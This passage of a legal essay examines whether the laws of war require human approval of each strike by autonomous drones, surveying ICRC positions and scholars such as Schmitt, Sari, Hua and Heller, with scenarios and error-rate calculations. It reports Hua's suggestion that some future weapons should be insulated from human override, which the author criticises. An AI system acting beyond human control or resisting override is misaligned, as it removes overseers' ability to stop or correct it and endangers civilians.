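Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether offensive or defensive. It does not specify when an attack starts or what separates one attack from the next.

What counts as one attack rarely matters with a rifle. With a drone, an army could sidestep an approval rule by treating a six-hour mission as one attack. If a new attack instead begins each time the drone selects a vehicle, a drone that strikes twelve vehicles needs twelve decisions after launch.

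In a 2021 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac considered several points at which an attack might begin, as Sari recounts. It might begin when someone activates the weapon, when the weapon identifies a possible target, or when it selects that target for the use of force. Sari also cites the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, who notes that the narrowest definition, which counts every firing as an attack, would practically rule out autonomous weapons.

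The ICRC combines two of these ideas, treating each engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack that begins at activation. On this view, the drone's twelve strikes are twelve attacks that all began at launch. The ICRC compares this to landmines, since some rules that usually apply to attacks apply to a mine from the moment soldiers lay it. It also argues that people must make the legal assessments, and that with an autonomous weapon they can do so only before activation.

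The second argument is weaker than the first. It places the start of the attack at the last moment when a person can still judge it, but someone could equally conclude that judgment at that moment comes too early. Under the ICRC's definition, a single signature at launch could satisfy a rule requiring approval "before each attack" if the signer had considered every possible strike. An approval rule therefore needs its own definition of when an attack begins.

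The definition also affects proportionality. Several states, including Britain, France and Germany, weigh civilian harm against the military advantage of an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for strikes that serve a common, limited objective, such as destroying the radars that make up one air-defence system. If twelve vehicles have nothing in common except that they match a description, each strike needs its own calculation. Otherwise, an army could call the whole mission one attack and use the military value of the first few tanks to excuse heavy civilian losses around the last.

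### The case that no approval duty exists

Schmitt and Thurnher concede that proportionality and precautions require subjective judgments that machines will probably be unable to make for the foreseeable future. But they deny that a person has to make these judgments just before the strike. People can make them when they program the weapon, when they adjust its settings, and above all when a commander decides to send the weapon into a particular area.

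For example, a commander might judge that destroying a tank during intense fighting would justify the expected death of one civilian, and set the drone to hold fire whenever sensor data suggest that more would die. The commander makes the legal judgment, and the drone applies the resulting limit. Schmitt and Thurnher compare such settings to rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may fire, which are often stricter than the law.

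Their account fits paragraph 2(a) fairly well. A commander who launches the drone does "decide upon an attack", and the clause does not limit the time between decision and strike. But the duties of constant care and cancellation continue after launch, and a single early decision looks less adequate for meeting them. Schmitt and Thurnher partly recognise this. They propose no time limit, but they warn that launching a weapon is generally less reasonable the longer it will run without new human input, because civilians' habits change and its settings may be based on old information.

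Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, goes further and argues that Article 57 requires a certain analysis but not that a human perform it. Jensen says weapons should have to apply the law as well as possible, even if no human could do so that well, and points out that governments disagree about what the law requires. In 2019 Greece and Germany supported the view that it requires some human control over selecting and engaging targets. The same year Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, said that there was "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system".

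This disagreement is good evidence that states have not accepted a new customary rule requiring human judgment. It is weaker evidence about what the treaty already means, because governments can disagree about a text even when one reading is better than another.

Jensen also uses a scenario from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot attacks an enemy position in bad weather. The pilot cannot see the target properly and relies on the staff who checked it and on the aircraft's computers. Such attacks are routine, so the law cannot require the person who releases a weapon to verify the target personally. But the staff had examined and approved that position, whereas nobody has examined the vehicle that the drone finds and strikes by itself. The scenario therefore does not show that an army can attack without anyone judging the target.

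Jensen's conclusion also holds only if a weapon that selects its own targets can apply distinction and proportionality, and Jensen leaves open whether technology will make this possible. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI systems cannot make the contextual judgments that proportionality requires. If that is right, Jensen's reading permits much less in practice than it seems to, because an army would have to supply those judgments by other means or avoid attacks that need them.

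A 2018 guest post on the ICRC's law blog, which does not represent the organisation's position, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that autonomous control is a form of human control, because the weapon's software carries out a decision process that people defined. On this view, the choice is between a human decision made at the time of the attack and one made earlier and stored in software. The author accepts that legal duties may require considerable direct human involvement in some attacks, but not in all.

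The post is a useful correction to the idea that machines are taking over decisions, but a person can control a weapon without knowing about its target. An engineer who finished the software two years ago cannot have verified whether a vehicle on the road today is an ambulance. With machine learning, people also define the decision process only indirectly, by choosing the training data and method.

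In a related objection, a reader commenting on the post asked how programmers could control what a machine learns later. The author replied that developers would have to restrict in advance what a weapon could learn, and test the result. Developers can at least attempt this if the model stops learning before it is used. The author left open whether a weapon that keeps learning after deployment would need a separate legal review for each significant new behaviour.

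Even opponents of a general duty to obtain human approval accept rules that could require it in particular attacks. Schmitt and Thurnher hold that an army may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm without lowering the chance of success or putting its operator at significant risk. They add that attackers must use outside means of identifying a target when doing so is militarily feasible and would measurably improve identification.

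Schmitt and Thurnher's example of an outside means is an extra surveillance aircraft, but an operator looking at the drone's picture is arguably one too. By their test, the law would require human review whenever it measurably reduced mistaken identifications and the radio link and time allowed it. If reviewers caught nothing the machine missed, the law would not require them. If they made the results worse, as Hua fears they might, the duty to choose the least harmful means could count against approval.

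### The case for human judgment close to the attack

The ICRC set out its legal position in October 2025 and reissued the paper in March 2026 with a summary and editorial updates. In both versions, it says that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. This does not mean that a person must approve each attack.

In line with its view of when an attack begins, the ICRC says the human judgment must come before activation. The user must consider every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, and allow for all relevant changes that are reasonably foreseeable. Nobody could do this for a drone that spends six hours searching a city for vans that might be carrying fighters.

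The ICRC therefore wants strict limits set before launch. Autonomous weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. There should also be limits on how long they operate, over what area, and how many strikes they make. The ICRC also wants people to supervise the weapons and be able to deactivate them in time, which amounts to a veto. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people.

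Much of this is a proposal for a new treaty. The ICRC derives the limits from existing law but accepts that states disagree about what that law requires and that it leaves some questions unanswered.

The paper comes closest to requiring approval when it discusses the choice of weapon. If a commander could feasibly have used a weapon that let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce civilian harm, the ICRC thinks the rules on precautions may have required the commander to choose it. The commander could not defend choosing an autonomous weapon by pointing out that it was too fast for anyone to stop. Schmitt and Thurnher take a similar position, but they give more explicit weight to the mission's success and the operator's safety.

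David Akerson, another critic of autonomous weapons, claims that autonomy breaches the duty of constant care in the first paragraph of Article 57. Taken literally, his claim implies a requirement for continuous attention, not approval. An operator who approves a strike and immediately turns to the next proposed target is no longer taking care while the missile is in flight. A supervisor who watches throughout and can stop the weapon may take constant care without approving anything.

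If constant care meant that a person must be able to intervene at every moment, it would also rule out many ordinary weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher mention an air-launched missile with a range of up to 2,000 miles. Jensen quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre's remark that nobody has been able to abort an attack after launch since the first person "hurled a rock in anger". A narrower version of Akerson's claim is easier to defend, namely that an army fails to take constant care if it could keep watching its drone with little disadvantage to itself and chooses not to.

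Yuval Shany, a former member of the UN Human Rights Committee, approached the question in 2025 from human rights law, which the ICRC's papers leave aside. The right to life forbids arbitrary killing, so the argument has a different focus from one based on Article 57. It concerns whether anyone considered the case of the individual a weapon kills, as well as how many civilians the weapon harms on average.

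An argument from human rights law would support requiring approval of each attack only if it showed that a person must judge each killing separately, not just the decision to launch. The requirement would apply mainly to attacks that endanger people, since destroying an unmanned radar kills nobody. The International Court of Justice also held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that the laws of war determine whether a killing in wartime is arbitrary. If those laws permit the launch, human rights law can require approval only if it adds a requirement that the laws of war don't contain.

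Roff and Moyes's demand, described earlier, is still the closest to approval of each attack, but even they allow one judgment to cover several targets.

### How long a judgment made at launch remains valid

Most of these lawyers agree that people must make the legal judgments about an attack, and may use machines to help. They disagree about how far ahead of a strike people may make the assessments that the law requires, how long these remain valid after activation, and whether someone must keep them up to date. The 2021 SIPRI report left these questions open.

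Sari divides the duty to verify targets into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target falls into a lawful category, and confirming that the object about to be struck is that target. Before launch, a commander can decide that a certain type of armoured vehicle is a military objective, but cannot confirm that a particular object on a road is such a vehicle, because the drone has not found it yet.

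The wording of Article 57 supports Sari on this point. It requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which suggests actual objects rather than a description. Courts have applied the law the same way. After the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town in 1991, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did not accept a general claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. It looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

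Sari concludes that nobody can finish verifying a target when activating an autonomous weapon. Nobody can finish assessing proportionality then either, since the expected civilian harm depends on who is near the target. Both duties continue after launch until somebody or something has carried them out.

How much this matters depends on the weapon. Sari describes the Harpy, an Israeli drone that homes in on radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of hostile radars and aborts the attack if the signal stops. An object is a hostile radar because it emits such a signal, so the drone has to interpret little beyond the signal itself.

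A weapon that recognises vehicles with a trained model relies on features that usually go with being a tank, such as an outline or a pattern of heat, so its identification is less directly connected to the legal category. Sari suggests that if the weapon also adjusts those features or its thresholds, it becomes hard to say whether it is still applying the commander's legal decision or making a new one. That concern does not arise in the same way for a model fixed before use.

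It might seem to follow that a person must approve each target. Sari does not draw this conclusion, because nothing in the clause on verification reserves these tasks to humans. An army can meet the remaining duties in three ways:

- A person can make the remaining assessments after the weapon has found a target, using the information it sends back. This comes close to approval of each attack, and it slows the weapon down.
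- The weapon can assess proportionality and the other precautions itself, which is beyond current technology.
- The weapon can break off whenever it detects a risk of harm to civilians or civilian objects. This avoids the hardest judgments but rules out many lawful attacks, and in most places almost any explosion may damage some civilian property.

The ICRC holds that only people may determine whether a target is lawful. Sari also argues that if this is true, and nobody can do it before the weapon finds the target, then no autonomous weapon could comply with the law. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. Sari therefore thinks the ICRC should give up the claim that people may never delegate legal assessments to machines.

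The ICRC could reply that its limits make the problem small. In a desert where the only vehicles are tanks, judging the description is as good as judging each vehicle. This reply is convincing as long as no other vehicles enter the desert. In the earlier example of open country with only twenty civilian vehicles, about 4% of the nominations were wrong.

The dispute is therefore mainly about how much circumstances may change before a judgment made at launch is no longer adequate, and whether a machine may complete the verification of a target. Requiring a person to judge the target just before the attack would settle both questions, if that person had enough time and information. But there are other solutions, and current law gives no clear reason to prefer this one.

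### Civilians who arrive after launch

At 6:00 a.m., a commander sends a drone to hunt armoured vehicles over open country for six hours. Overnight surveillance found no civilians there. At 8:30, fighting in a nearby town drives families onto the road. By 9:20, thirty people are resting beside a broken-down armoured troop carrier near a bridge, and the drone's model matches the carrier to its target profile.

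The drone has correctly identified the carrier as a lawful target. The problem is the thirty people next to it, whom nobody could have counted at six o'clock.

Lawyers who think a decision at launch can be enough would mainly ask whether the commander acted reasonably at six. They would consider what intelligence suggested about the town, how well the drone could detect people near a target, and what limit on civilian harm the commander had set. The military lawyer Alan Schuller would similarly judge the launch by whether lawful results were reasonably predictable. If the commander had good reason to expect an empty road and had set the drone to hold fire near groups of people, the launch may have been lawful even if the sensors failed and all thirty died.

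If a patrol reports the families at nine o'clock, an attack on the carrier would apparently become disproportionate, so the duty to cancel or suspend it would apply. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves imagine operators adjusting a weapon remotely after reports of displaced civilians. If the radio link works and headquarters does nothing for twenty minutes, headquarters breaches this duty on almost any reading. To comply, headquarters needs to receive the report and be able to recall the drone, but it doesn't need to approve each strike.

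The launch would face a stricter test under the ICRC's reading. Fighting near a town often makes people flee, so the commander probably ought to have foreseen civilians on the road at some point during the six-hour mission. If so, the launch was unlawful, whatever the drone later did. A thirty-minute mission with someone watching the road might have been lawful. If nobody could have foreseen that the families would arrive, the launch might still be lawful, but the supervisor would have to stop the drone on noticing them.

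Roff and Moyes would want a person to make a fresh judgment before the drone attacked the carrier. That check could save the families even if no patrol had reported them, because the operator would have to look at the scene. The check would not help if the picture showed only a blur of heat around the carrier, or if the officer had approved every matching vehicle in the area as a single attack at six o'clock.

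If the enemy jams the link at a quarter to nine, headquarters can still hear from the patrol but cannot reach the drone. Under the customary rule it has to do only what is feasible, which may be nothing, so the legality of the strike again depends on the launch and on how the commander set the drone to behave without a link. The ICRC would want the drone to deactivate itself in such a case. If the law required approval of each strike after the drone had found its target, the drone could not attack until the link came back, which would protect the families but also any armoured vehicles in the area.

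## The argument that learning weapons comply better without approval

Lawyers who want people to control each attack often appeal to the duty of constant care. Hua appeals to the same duty to argue against a general approval rule. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A learning weapon can handle more data than a person can, and faster.
2. The weapon's reasoning is opaque, so an approver cannot spot faults in it.
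3. An approver may reject a good choice of target because it looks unfamiliar.
4. The duty of constant care exists to spare civilians.
5. Therefore, a rule that requires approval before every attack can defeat the purpose of the duty.

Hua's objection to a blanket rule is fairly modest, because Hua accepts that some learning weapons may need human control to comply with the law and wants lawyers to decide case by case. But Hua also suggests that people should have no way to override some future weapons, a claim that needs much stronger support.

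### Data, speed and hidden reasoning

Military analysts often have more intelligence than they can read. Hua describes targeting as a cycle of six steps, from setting objectives to assessing the results of a strike, and each step adds delay. A learning weapon could keep revising its plans as it observes the battlefield. Roff and Moyes feared that people far from the fighting would judge attacks badly. Hua replies that a learning weapon would use information from the fighting directly in its plans.

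A drone that only looks for armoured vehicles does not reassess an attack as new data arrives. A weapon that did might also change what the commander had decided at launch, such as which targets were worth a risk to civilians. Extra data helps only if it includes the relevant facts. If the only record of a local truce is a note on a liaison officer's desk, the weapon cannot take the truce into account, however fast it works.

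Hua's main evidence that machines could make such decisions well is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without records of human games. It soon played far better than any person and found strategies that human players had overlooked.

AlphaGo Zero had advantages that no weapon has. Both players in Go see the whole board, the rules never change, and every game has a definite result, so the program could learn which choices had worked. After a strike on a building, it may take months to find out how many civilians were inside. If a weapon learned from its own sensors' count, it would record a strike as a success even if the strike killed six people the sensors had missed. Engineers could train the weapon in simulated towns instead, but its skill would then depend on how well the simulation predicted where families take shelter.

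Go also has a built-in score. In war, someone has to decide how much weight to give a civilian's death against the destruction of a tank, and the law doesn't set a number. Hua thinks programmers could assign weights to a weapon's various goals, and points to a machine-learning system that has given coherent answers to some questions in bioethics. But a weapon could apply its weights consistently and still value civilian lives far too little.

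Hua's point about opacity is stronger. When a weapon follows programmed rules, a supervisor may notice a faulty step before it leads to a faulty attack, but a deep-learning model has no such steps to inspect. The US Department of Defense has started a programme to develop systems that explain their outputs. Hua objects that explanations simplify and take time to produce and read. Hua also quotes Andreas Matthias, who thinks people cannot meaningfully intervene when a machine has better information than they do or works too fast for them.

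However, an approver can judge a target without understanding how the weapon chose it. Someone who sees a red cross on a vehicle's roof does not need to know why the model gave it a score of 0.93. The weapon may have much information that the approver lacks, but one fact that only the approver knows can rule out the attack. Matthias's point holds for defences against incoming missiles, where nobody has time to look, and for choices that depend on more sensor readings than any display could show.

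The model's opacity also makes it harder to do without a human approver. If people can't follow its reasoning during an attack, they can't follow it before launch either, so an army has to rely mainly on trials to find out whether the weapon is safe to use.

### Targets X and Y

To show how human control could do harm, Hua imagines a learning weapon that plans to strike target X, which would cause ten civilian casualties. A supervisor overrides it and chooses target Y, which seems more obviously lawful because the situation resembles a familiar pattern, although some of the facts are different. According to the printed article, Y in fact leads to "less than ten civilian casualties".

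This must be a slip. If Y causes fewer casualties than X, the supervisor has spared civilians, and the example supports human control. But Hua concludes from the example that the duty of constant care would require insulating the weapon from human control, which makes sense only if Y causes more than ten casualties.

In a corrected version, X causes ten casualties and Y causes, say, fourteen. X might be an ammunition store in a busy district, and Y a similar store in a warehouse at the edge of town, where the buildings are usually empty at night. The supervisor does not know that refugees recently moved in next to the warehouse.

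This could happen, but the supervisor in the example has more power than an approver needs. Someone who can only approve or refuse the attack on X cannot order a strike on Y instead. Refusing X would prevent the strike and any civilian casualties from it, though the enemy would keep the ammunition.

The example also assumes fixed numbers of casualties for each strike, but a real supervisor has only forecasts. If the army strikes Y, investigators may eventually count fourteen casualties, but nobody can count the casualties a strike on X would have caused. An army could therefore fight a whole war without learning whether its supervisors' interventions had helped. To find out, it would have to run exercises or simulations whose organisers knew the truth about both targets.

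The weapon's own casualty forecast may also be too low, because a weapon that picks the target with the lowest estimate will tend to pick one it has underestimated. Suppose that striking any one of ten targets would cause ten casualties, and that the weapon's estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of three. The lowest estimate will average about 5.4, but the strike will still cause ten casualties. People who choose the lowest of several estimates make the same mistake, but the error grows with the number of options, and a weapon can compare far more targets than a person can.

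Because a learning weapon's reasoning is opaque, a supervisor watching a screen may also be unable to tell a brilliant but unfamiliar choice from a malfunction. The supervisor would have reason to defer to the weapon if its odd choices had usually turned out well in exercises, but without such a record it is sensible to refuse them.

Hua calls the tendency to reject a machine's good but surprising choices "reverse automation bias". Ordinary automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, is also a risk, and experimenters have studied it much more. Hua thinks machine learning may make it worse because people are inclined to trust sophisticated systems that are hard to understand. Hua does not estimate which bias is stronger. Hua recommends that developers test each weapon with different operators as well as in different terrain and weather, which would be useful whether or not the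 law required approval.

### Fewer deaths and fewer unlawful attacks

Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians. Akerson thinks autonomy breaches this duty. Hua argues instead that the duty may not require human input if that input leads to more civilian deaths. Hua roughly equates fewer casualties with better compliance, but one can occur without the other.

Suppose again that a strike on X would cause ten casualties and a strike on Y fourteen. If both are ammunition stores of similar military value, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose X, which is likely to endanger civilians less. Hua's argument is strongest in this case. But if X is a school with no military use, attacking it is unlawful even though it would harm fewer people. And if X is a single army lorry and Y is the headquarters directing an offensive, ten casualties may be excessive for X while fourteen are acceptable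 for Y.

The law also judges people by the information reasonably available to them when they decided. Nathan Wood, in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), traces this rule to the Hostages Case, a war crimes case. If the supervisor had good reason to expect six casualties at Y, the strike may have been lawful even though it caused fourteen. In that case, letting the weapon strike X would have spared four people but would not have prevented a violation of the law.

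Wood, who studies the ethics of military technology at Hamburg University of Technology, gives an example in which the weapon that would kill fewer people seems less lawful. An enemy command centre in a city usually has five to ten civilians inside, such as cleaners and secretaries. Wood supposes the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed autonomous drone would kill all the soldiers but would also shoot three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

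Wood concludes that the commander may use the drone, and must use it rather than the bomb. One objection is that the bomb kills civilians who are near a target, while the drone aims at civilians. Wood replies that the commander is directing both weapons at the command centre, that a drone cannot "attack" anyone in the legal sense because it is not an agent, and that a bomb cannot distinguish between people at all.

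This reply is plausible if the whole operation is one attack. But the ICRC treats each engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack. On that view, every shot at a cleaner is an attack on a civilian, and the commander knew before launch that there would probably be several. The example therefore depends on what counts as one attack, which is unsettled.

Wood's commander could presumably also turn off the drone's recognition of carried weapons, which has only medium reliability. The drone recognises uniforms with high reliability and can find all the soldiers by them, so this should spare most of the cleaners with little loss of military advantage. Alternatively, an operator could look at each person before the drone fired, if the radio link worked indoors and the delay did not ruin the mission. Wood gives a good reason to prefer the drone to the bomb, but does not compare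 the drone with and without human approval.

### Control as predictability

Hua builds on two earlier proposals for controlling autonomous weapons without requiring approval of every attack. One is "dynamic diligence", a standard the legal scholar Peter Margulies originally developed to decide when commanders are responsible for what their autonomous weapons do. The weapon must be able to request human review in riskier settings, such as cities with civilians, and people must be able to override it at any time. A drone might strike tanks in open country without approval but request it over a town.

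Margulies gives two reasons for not requiring approval everywhere. First, approval may not be feasible where speed is crucial, because waiting for it could make the mission fail. Second, it is an empirical question whether human input protects civilians or puts them at greater risk. Hua prefers the second argument, since it applies even when there is plenty of time, but faults Margulies for insisting on an override.

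A bigger problem with dynamic diligence is that it relies on the weapon to detect when a human should decide. A drone that fails to detect the people around a vehicle may also fail to detect that the setting is risky. A commander could avoid this by marking a town on a map before launch and requiring approval for any attack inside it, whatever the drone's sensors show.

Alan Schuller goes further than Margulies. Under Schuller's test of "reasonable predictability", a person may launch an autonomous weapon if they can reasonably predict that it will comply with the laws of war, and nobody has to approve or supervise its attacks after that. Programming alone can count as control, and designers can also limit the harm a weapon can do physically, for instance by giving it a small warhead. Schuller rejects near-certainty as unattainable, but thinks a standard lower than reasonable predictability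 would encourage people to blame computers for violations.

Hua endorses Schuller's test while regarding learning weapons as unpredictable by definition. These positions are compatible because the test requires people to predict only whether the weapon will comply with the law, not everything it will do. For example, someone can be confident that AlphaGo Zero will beat a beginner without being able to predict its moves. That confidence comes from a long record of wins, and a weapon would need a comparable record of lawful attacks.

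Hua keeps Schuller's test of reasonable predictability as a minimum and adds a duty to do better where possible, a standard of feasible optimal predictability. Suppose lawyers regard a 95% chance of a lawful result as reasonable, and a drone can attack a convoy at one place with a 96% chance or at another with a 99% chance. Schuller would permit either attack, but Hua would require the second.

Hua bases this duty on military necessity, the principle that forbids more harm than is needed to weaken the enemy. The law does not require soldiers under the pressure of combat to find the best lawful option. Hua argues that a machine can compare many more options, so more is feasible for it and the law should require more of it.

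A weapon programmed only to maximise its chance of complying would never fire, because holding fire breaks none of the rules on attacks. It therefore also needs a military goal, and someone must decide how much of that goal to give up for an extra percentage point of compliance. Hua expects the extra programming to cost almost nothing. But the weapon would also need accurate probabilities, and an uncorrected model's scores may be very inaccurate.

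### How many trials it takes

Anyone who launches a weapon without planning to approve its attacks needs evidence that it will behave lawfully. With an opaque model, most of that evidence has to come from trials. Suppose testers show the drone's model a series of civilian vehicles and record whether it would attack each one. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. After n trials with no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

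(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without an error, the true error rate could be as high as 1%. Testers need 3,000 trials without an error to bring that upper limit down to 0.1%. A single error in those 3,000 trials would raise it to about 0.16%.

A computer can process 3,000 stored pictures quickly. It is harder to ensure that the trials are independent and represent the conditions in which soldiers will use the weapon. Pictures of the same lorry taken a second apart are nearly a single trial. If all 3,000 pictures came from ten films, each showing one vehicle, they might be worth little more than ten trials, which would leave an upper bound of 26%.

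The trials must also match the conditions of the war. Suppose testers want to bound the error rate at 0.1% in each combination of five kinds of weather, three light levels and four types of terrain. They would need 180,000 trials across the sixty combinations, all without an error. Even then, an enemy can look for conditions the trials didn't cover, for example by moving at dusk with branches tied to its vehicles.

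An error rate of 0.1% can still produce many mistakes. In the six-hour mission described earlier, six hundred civilian vehicles drove through the area. At that error rate, the drone would wrongly match 0.6 of them on average, so a hundred such missions would produce about sixty mistaken matches.

Trials like these also test only recognition. Testers can mark the model's answers because they know which pictures show a bus. They cannot mark judgments of proportionality in the same way, because reasonable commanders can disagree about how much harm is excessive. Testers could check whether a weapon stays below a casualty limit that a commander has set, but not whether the limit was right.

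All of this assumes that the model does not change after testing. Hua expects learning weapons to keep changing in the field, although in 2020 Hua reported that deep learning only helped human operators identify targets.

Since then, armies have started using weapons that can do more by themselves. Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), lists Russia's Lancet and Ukraine's Punisher, drones that can attack without human intervention, although a person normally supervises them. Wood writes that most current autonomous weapons attack equipment, such as radars, tanks and missiles. Neither Heller nor Wood describes a weapon in use that keeps learning in the field.

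Weapons that stay fixed during use can meet Schuller's test more easily. But a fixed weapon lacks one of the main advantages in Hua's argument, because it cannot improve its judgement from experience during the battle.

### Comparing weapons with soldiers

Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, thinks an army may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the weapon complies with the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers would there. Heller thinks weapons may meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but could take decades to meet it in close fighting in cities, or never meet it.

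Heller argues that critics compare weapons with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and stays calm. In one study, sleep loss, extreme weather and other stresses impaired the thinking of experienced US Army Rangers and Navy SEALs more than alcohol intoxication would have. In another, anxiety almost doubled police officers' error rate in deciding whether to shoot a suspect, to nearly 20%.

People who approve drone strikes from a distance may be tired and rushed, but they rarely fear for their lives, so these studies apply to them only partly. A 1993 study that Heller cites is closer to their work. In six 18-minute simulations, naval officers judged how threatening incoming aircraft were. They gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusions and ignored how reliable its sources were. Experienced officers did no better than trainees.

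Heller would replace human control during attacks with "meaningful human certification", an idea from M. L. Cummings. People would choose a lawful target or type of target and establish beforehand that the weapon could carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers. They could do this calmly, with time to check and consult, but they would know less about the attack itself. For example, someone who certified a drone at six in the morning could not have known about the thirty people who would be resting beside a troop carrier at 9:20.

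Trabucco and Heller, in *Beyond the Ban* (2022), explain how researchers could compare weapons with soldiers. For each legal rule, they would list the mental tasks that compliance requires, measure how well weapons and soldiers perform them now, and estimate how much each could improve. They could then identify the situations in which each would do better.

One of Trabucco and Heller's two scenarios involves a civilian lorry carrying building supplies. To spare it, an attacker must recognise that it is a vehicle, that it is a lorry rather than a tank, that it is civilian, and that its load is not ammunition. If a weapon got each of these right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all four right only 81% of the time. If a tarpaulin covers the load, the last judgement may be impossible for both weapon and soldier.

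The other scenario comes from the war in Afghanistan. American soldiers saw women cutting grass in an area from which the enemy had attacked before. The soldiers mistook them for men, because the women were carrying the grass in their headscarves, and mistook their sickles for guns. The soldiers killed one and injured four, all aged between six and seventeen. Trabucco and Heller argue that a machine would not have been afraid, and that earlier attacks would not have led it to mistake the women for fighters.

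However, a model could also mistake a sickle for a gun, much as Wood's imagined drone mistakes mops for rifles. If engineers had trained it on data in which armed people were common in that area, it might be inclined to make the same mistake as the soldiers. An operator watching through a drone's camera would not have been in danger either, and could have waited for a better view. Trabucco and Heller call their analysis "impressionistic". Their evidence is also uneven, because they use records of real mistakes for soldiers but base part of their case for machines on a security system that detects weapons on people walking through a doorway with nearly 95% accuracy.

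In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic object, among other things, that machines have no conception of the value of a life. Heller replies to several critics in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), and says that Schwarz and Renic do not explain why this would make war more violent. Someone might still hold that killing by machine is wrong whatever its results, but that would be a moral objection rather than evidence about compliance.

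Heller also argues that the laws of war mostly depend on visible signs, such as a uniform, a white flag or raised hands, which a machine can learn to recognise. This is reasonable for many decisions about distinction, though Heller accepts that some need human judgement. It is less convincing for proportionality, because nothing visible on a target shows how many civilian deaths destroying it would justify.

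Marta Bo, another critic, points out that a weapon's accuracy in tests may not carry over to new circumstances. Heller answers that the same is true of soldiers. Machines can rehearse many more situations, and no exercise can give soldiers a realistic fear of death. But soldiers differ from one another, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake than a thousand drones running copies of one faulty model.

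Bo also notes the lack of statistics on soldiers' targeting errors. With such statistics, Heller's test could be fairly easy to pass. If researchers knew that soldiers wrongly attacked 2% of civilian vehicles in some situation, about 150 trials without an error would show that a weapon did better. Heller replies that psychological studies and records of shooting accuracy provide some evidence. They show that people make many mistakes under stress, but they do not give an error rate for each kind of attack. Since Heller puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon, the missing figures count against using it.

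Bo's objection that matters most for an approval rule is that many armies plan to combine people and machines, not to replace one with the other. Heller replies that if a machine's recommendations are accurate, the person is likely to be the problem, because people sometimes distrust good advice. In 2017, for instance, the American destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker after its captain had refused to trust a new automated navigation system. But the system had been "glitchy", so the captain had some reason for distrust. Heller concludes that people should be in the loop only when the weapon can't be trusted.

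That leaves out weapons that are good but imperfect. Suppose that in some situation soldiers would wrongly attack 2% of civilian vehicles and a drone 1%. The drone passes Heller's test. An approver who caught half of its errors would cut the rate to 0.5%, while one who caught none would only slow the drone down and perhaps refuse some lawful attacks. Comparing drones with soldiers does not show which kind of approver an army would have.

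## How often people catch a machine's errors, and when approval reduces harm

Whether approval saves civilians depends on how often approvers stop unlawful attacks, how often they refuse lawful ones, and what follows from each decision. Compare a weapon that needs approval for every attack with the same weapon attacking everything it nominates. Six quantities determine which of them harms fewer civilians:

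- u is the share of nominations that it would be unlawful to attack.
- c is the share of those that the approver stops.
- v is the rate of wrongful refusal, the share of lawful nominations that the approver rejects.
- h is the number of civilian casualties avoided per unlawful attack stopped.
- a is the number of extra casualties per wrongful refusal, for instance because the commander orders a worse attack instead.
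- d is the number of extra casualties per nomination that result from delay.

Out of all nominations, the approver rightly stops a share u·c and wrongly refuses a share (1 − u)·v. Approval therefore reduces casualties when

u·c·h > (1 − u)·v·a + d

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of nominations are unlawful, and that the approver stops 60% of those and refuses 5% of the lawful ones. Suppose also that stopping an unlawful attack spares four civilians and that delay does no harm. Out of 1,000 nominations, 50 are unlawful. The approver stops 30 of them, which spares 120 civilians, and also refuses about 48 of the 950 lawful ones. Approval reduces casualties unless each wrongful refusal leads to more than about 2.5 extra casualties on average.

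The table shows how this break-even value of a changes if the approver catches fewer errors or the weapon makes fewer. The other invented figures stay the same.

| Case | Unlawful attacks stopped per 1,000 nominations | Casualties avoided | Wrongful refusals | Break-even a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 5%, c = 60% | 30 | 120 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| u = 5%, c = 10% | 5 | 20 | 47.5 | 0.4 |
| u = 0.5%, c = 60% | 3 | 12 | 49.75 | 0.24 |

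Approval is less useful when the approver is inattentive. It is also less useful when the weapon is very accurate, because there are fewer errors to catch but the approver still wrongly refuses some attacks. Delay also lowers the break-even value, which would fall from 2.5 to about 1.5 if waiting for approval caused 0.05 casualties per nomination.

In the corrected version of Hua's example, a supervisor's substitute attack caused four more casualties than the one it replaced. If every wrongful refusal led to four more casualties, a would be 4, and approval would increase harm in all three cases. If one in ten did and the rest led to none, a would be 0.4, about the break-even value for the approver who catches only 10% of errors.

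The value of a can also be negative, because lawful attacks kill civilians too. If a refused attack would have killed one bystander and no other attack replaces it, the refusal spares that person. But the army loses the military advantage it would have gained, and civilians may be harmed later if the surviving tank shells their town.

### Casualties and unlawful attacks

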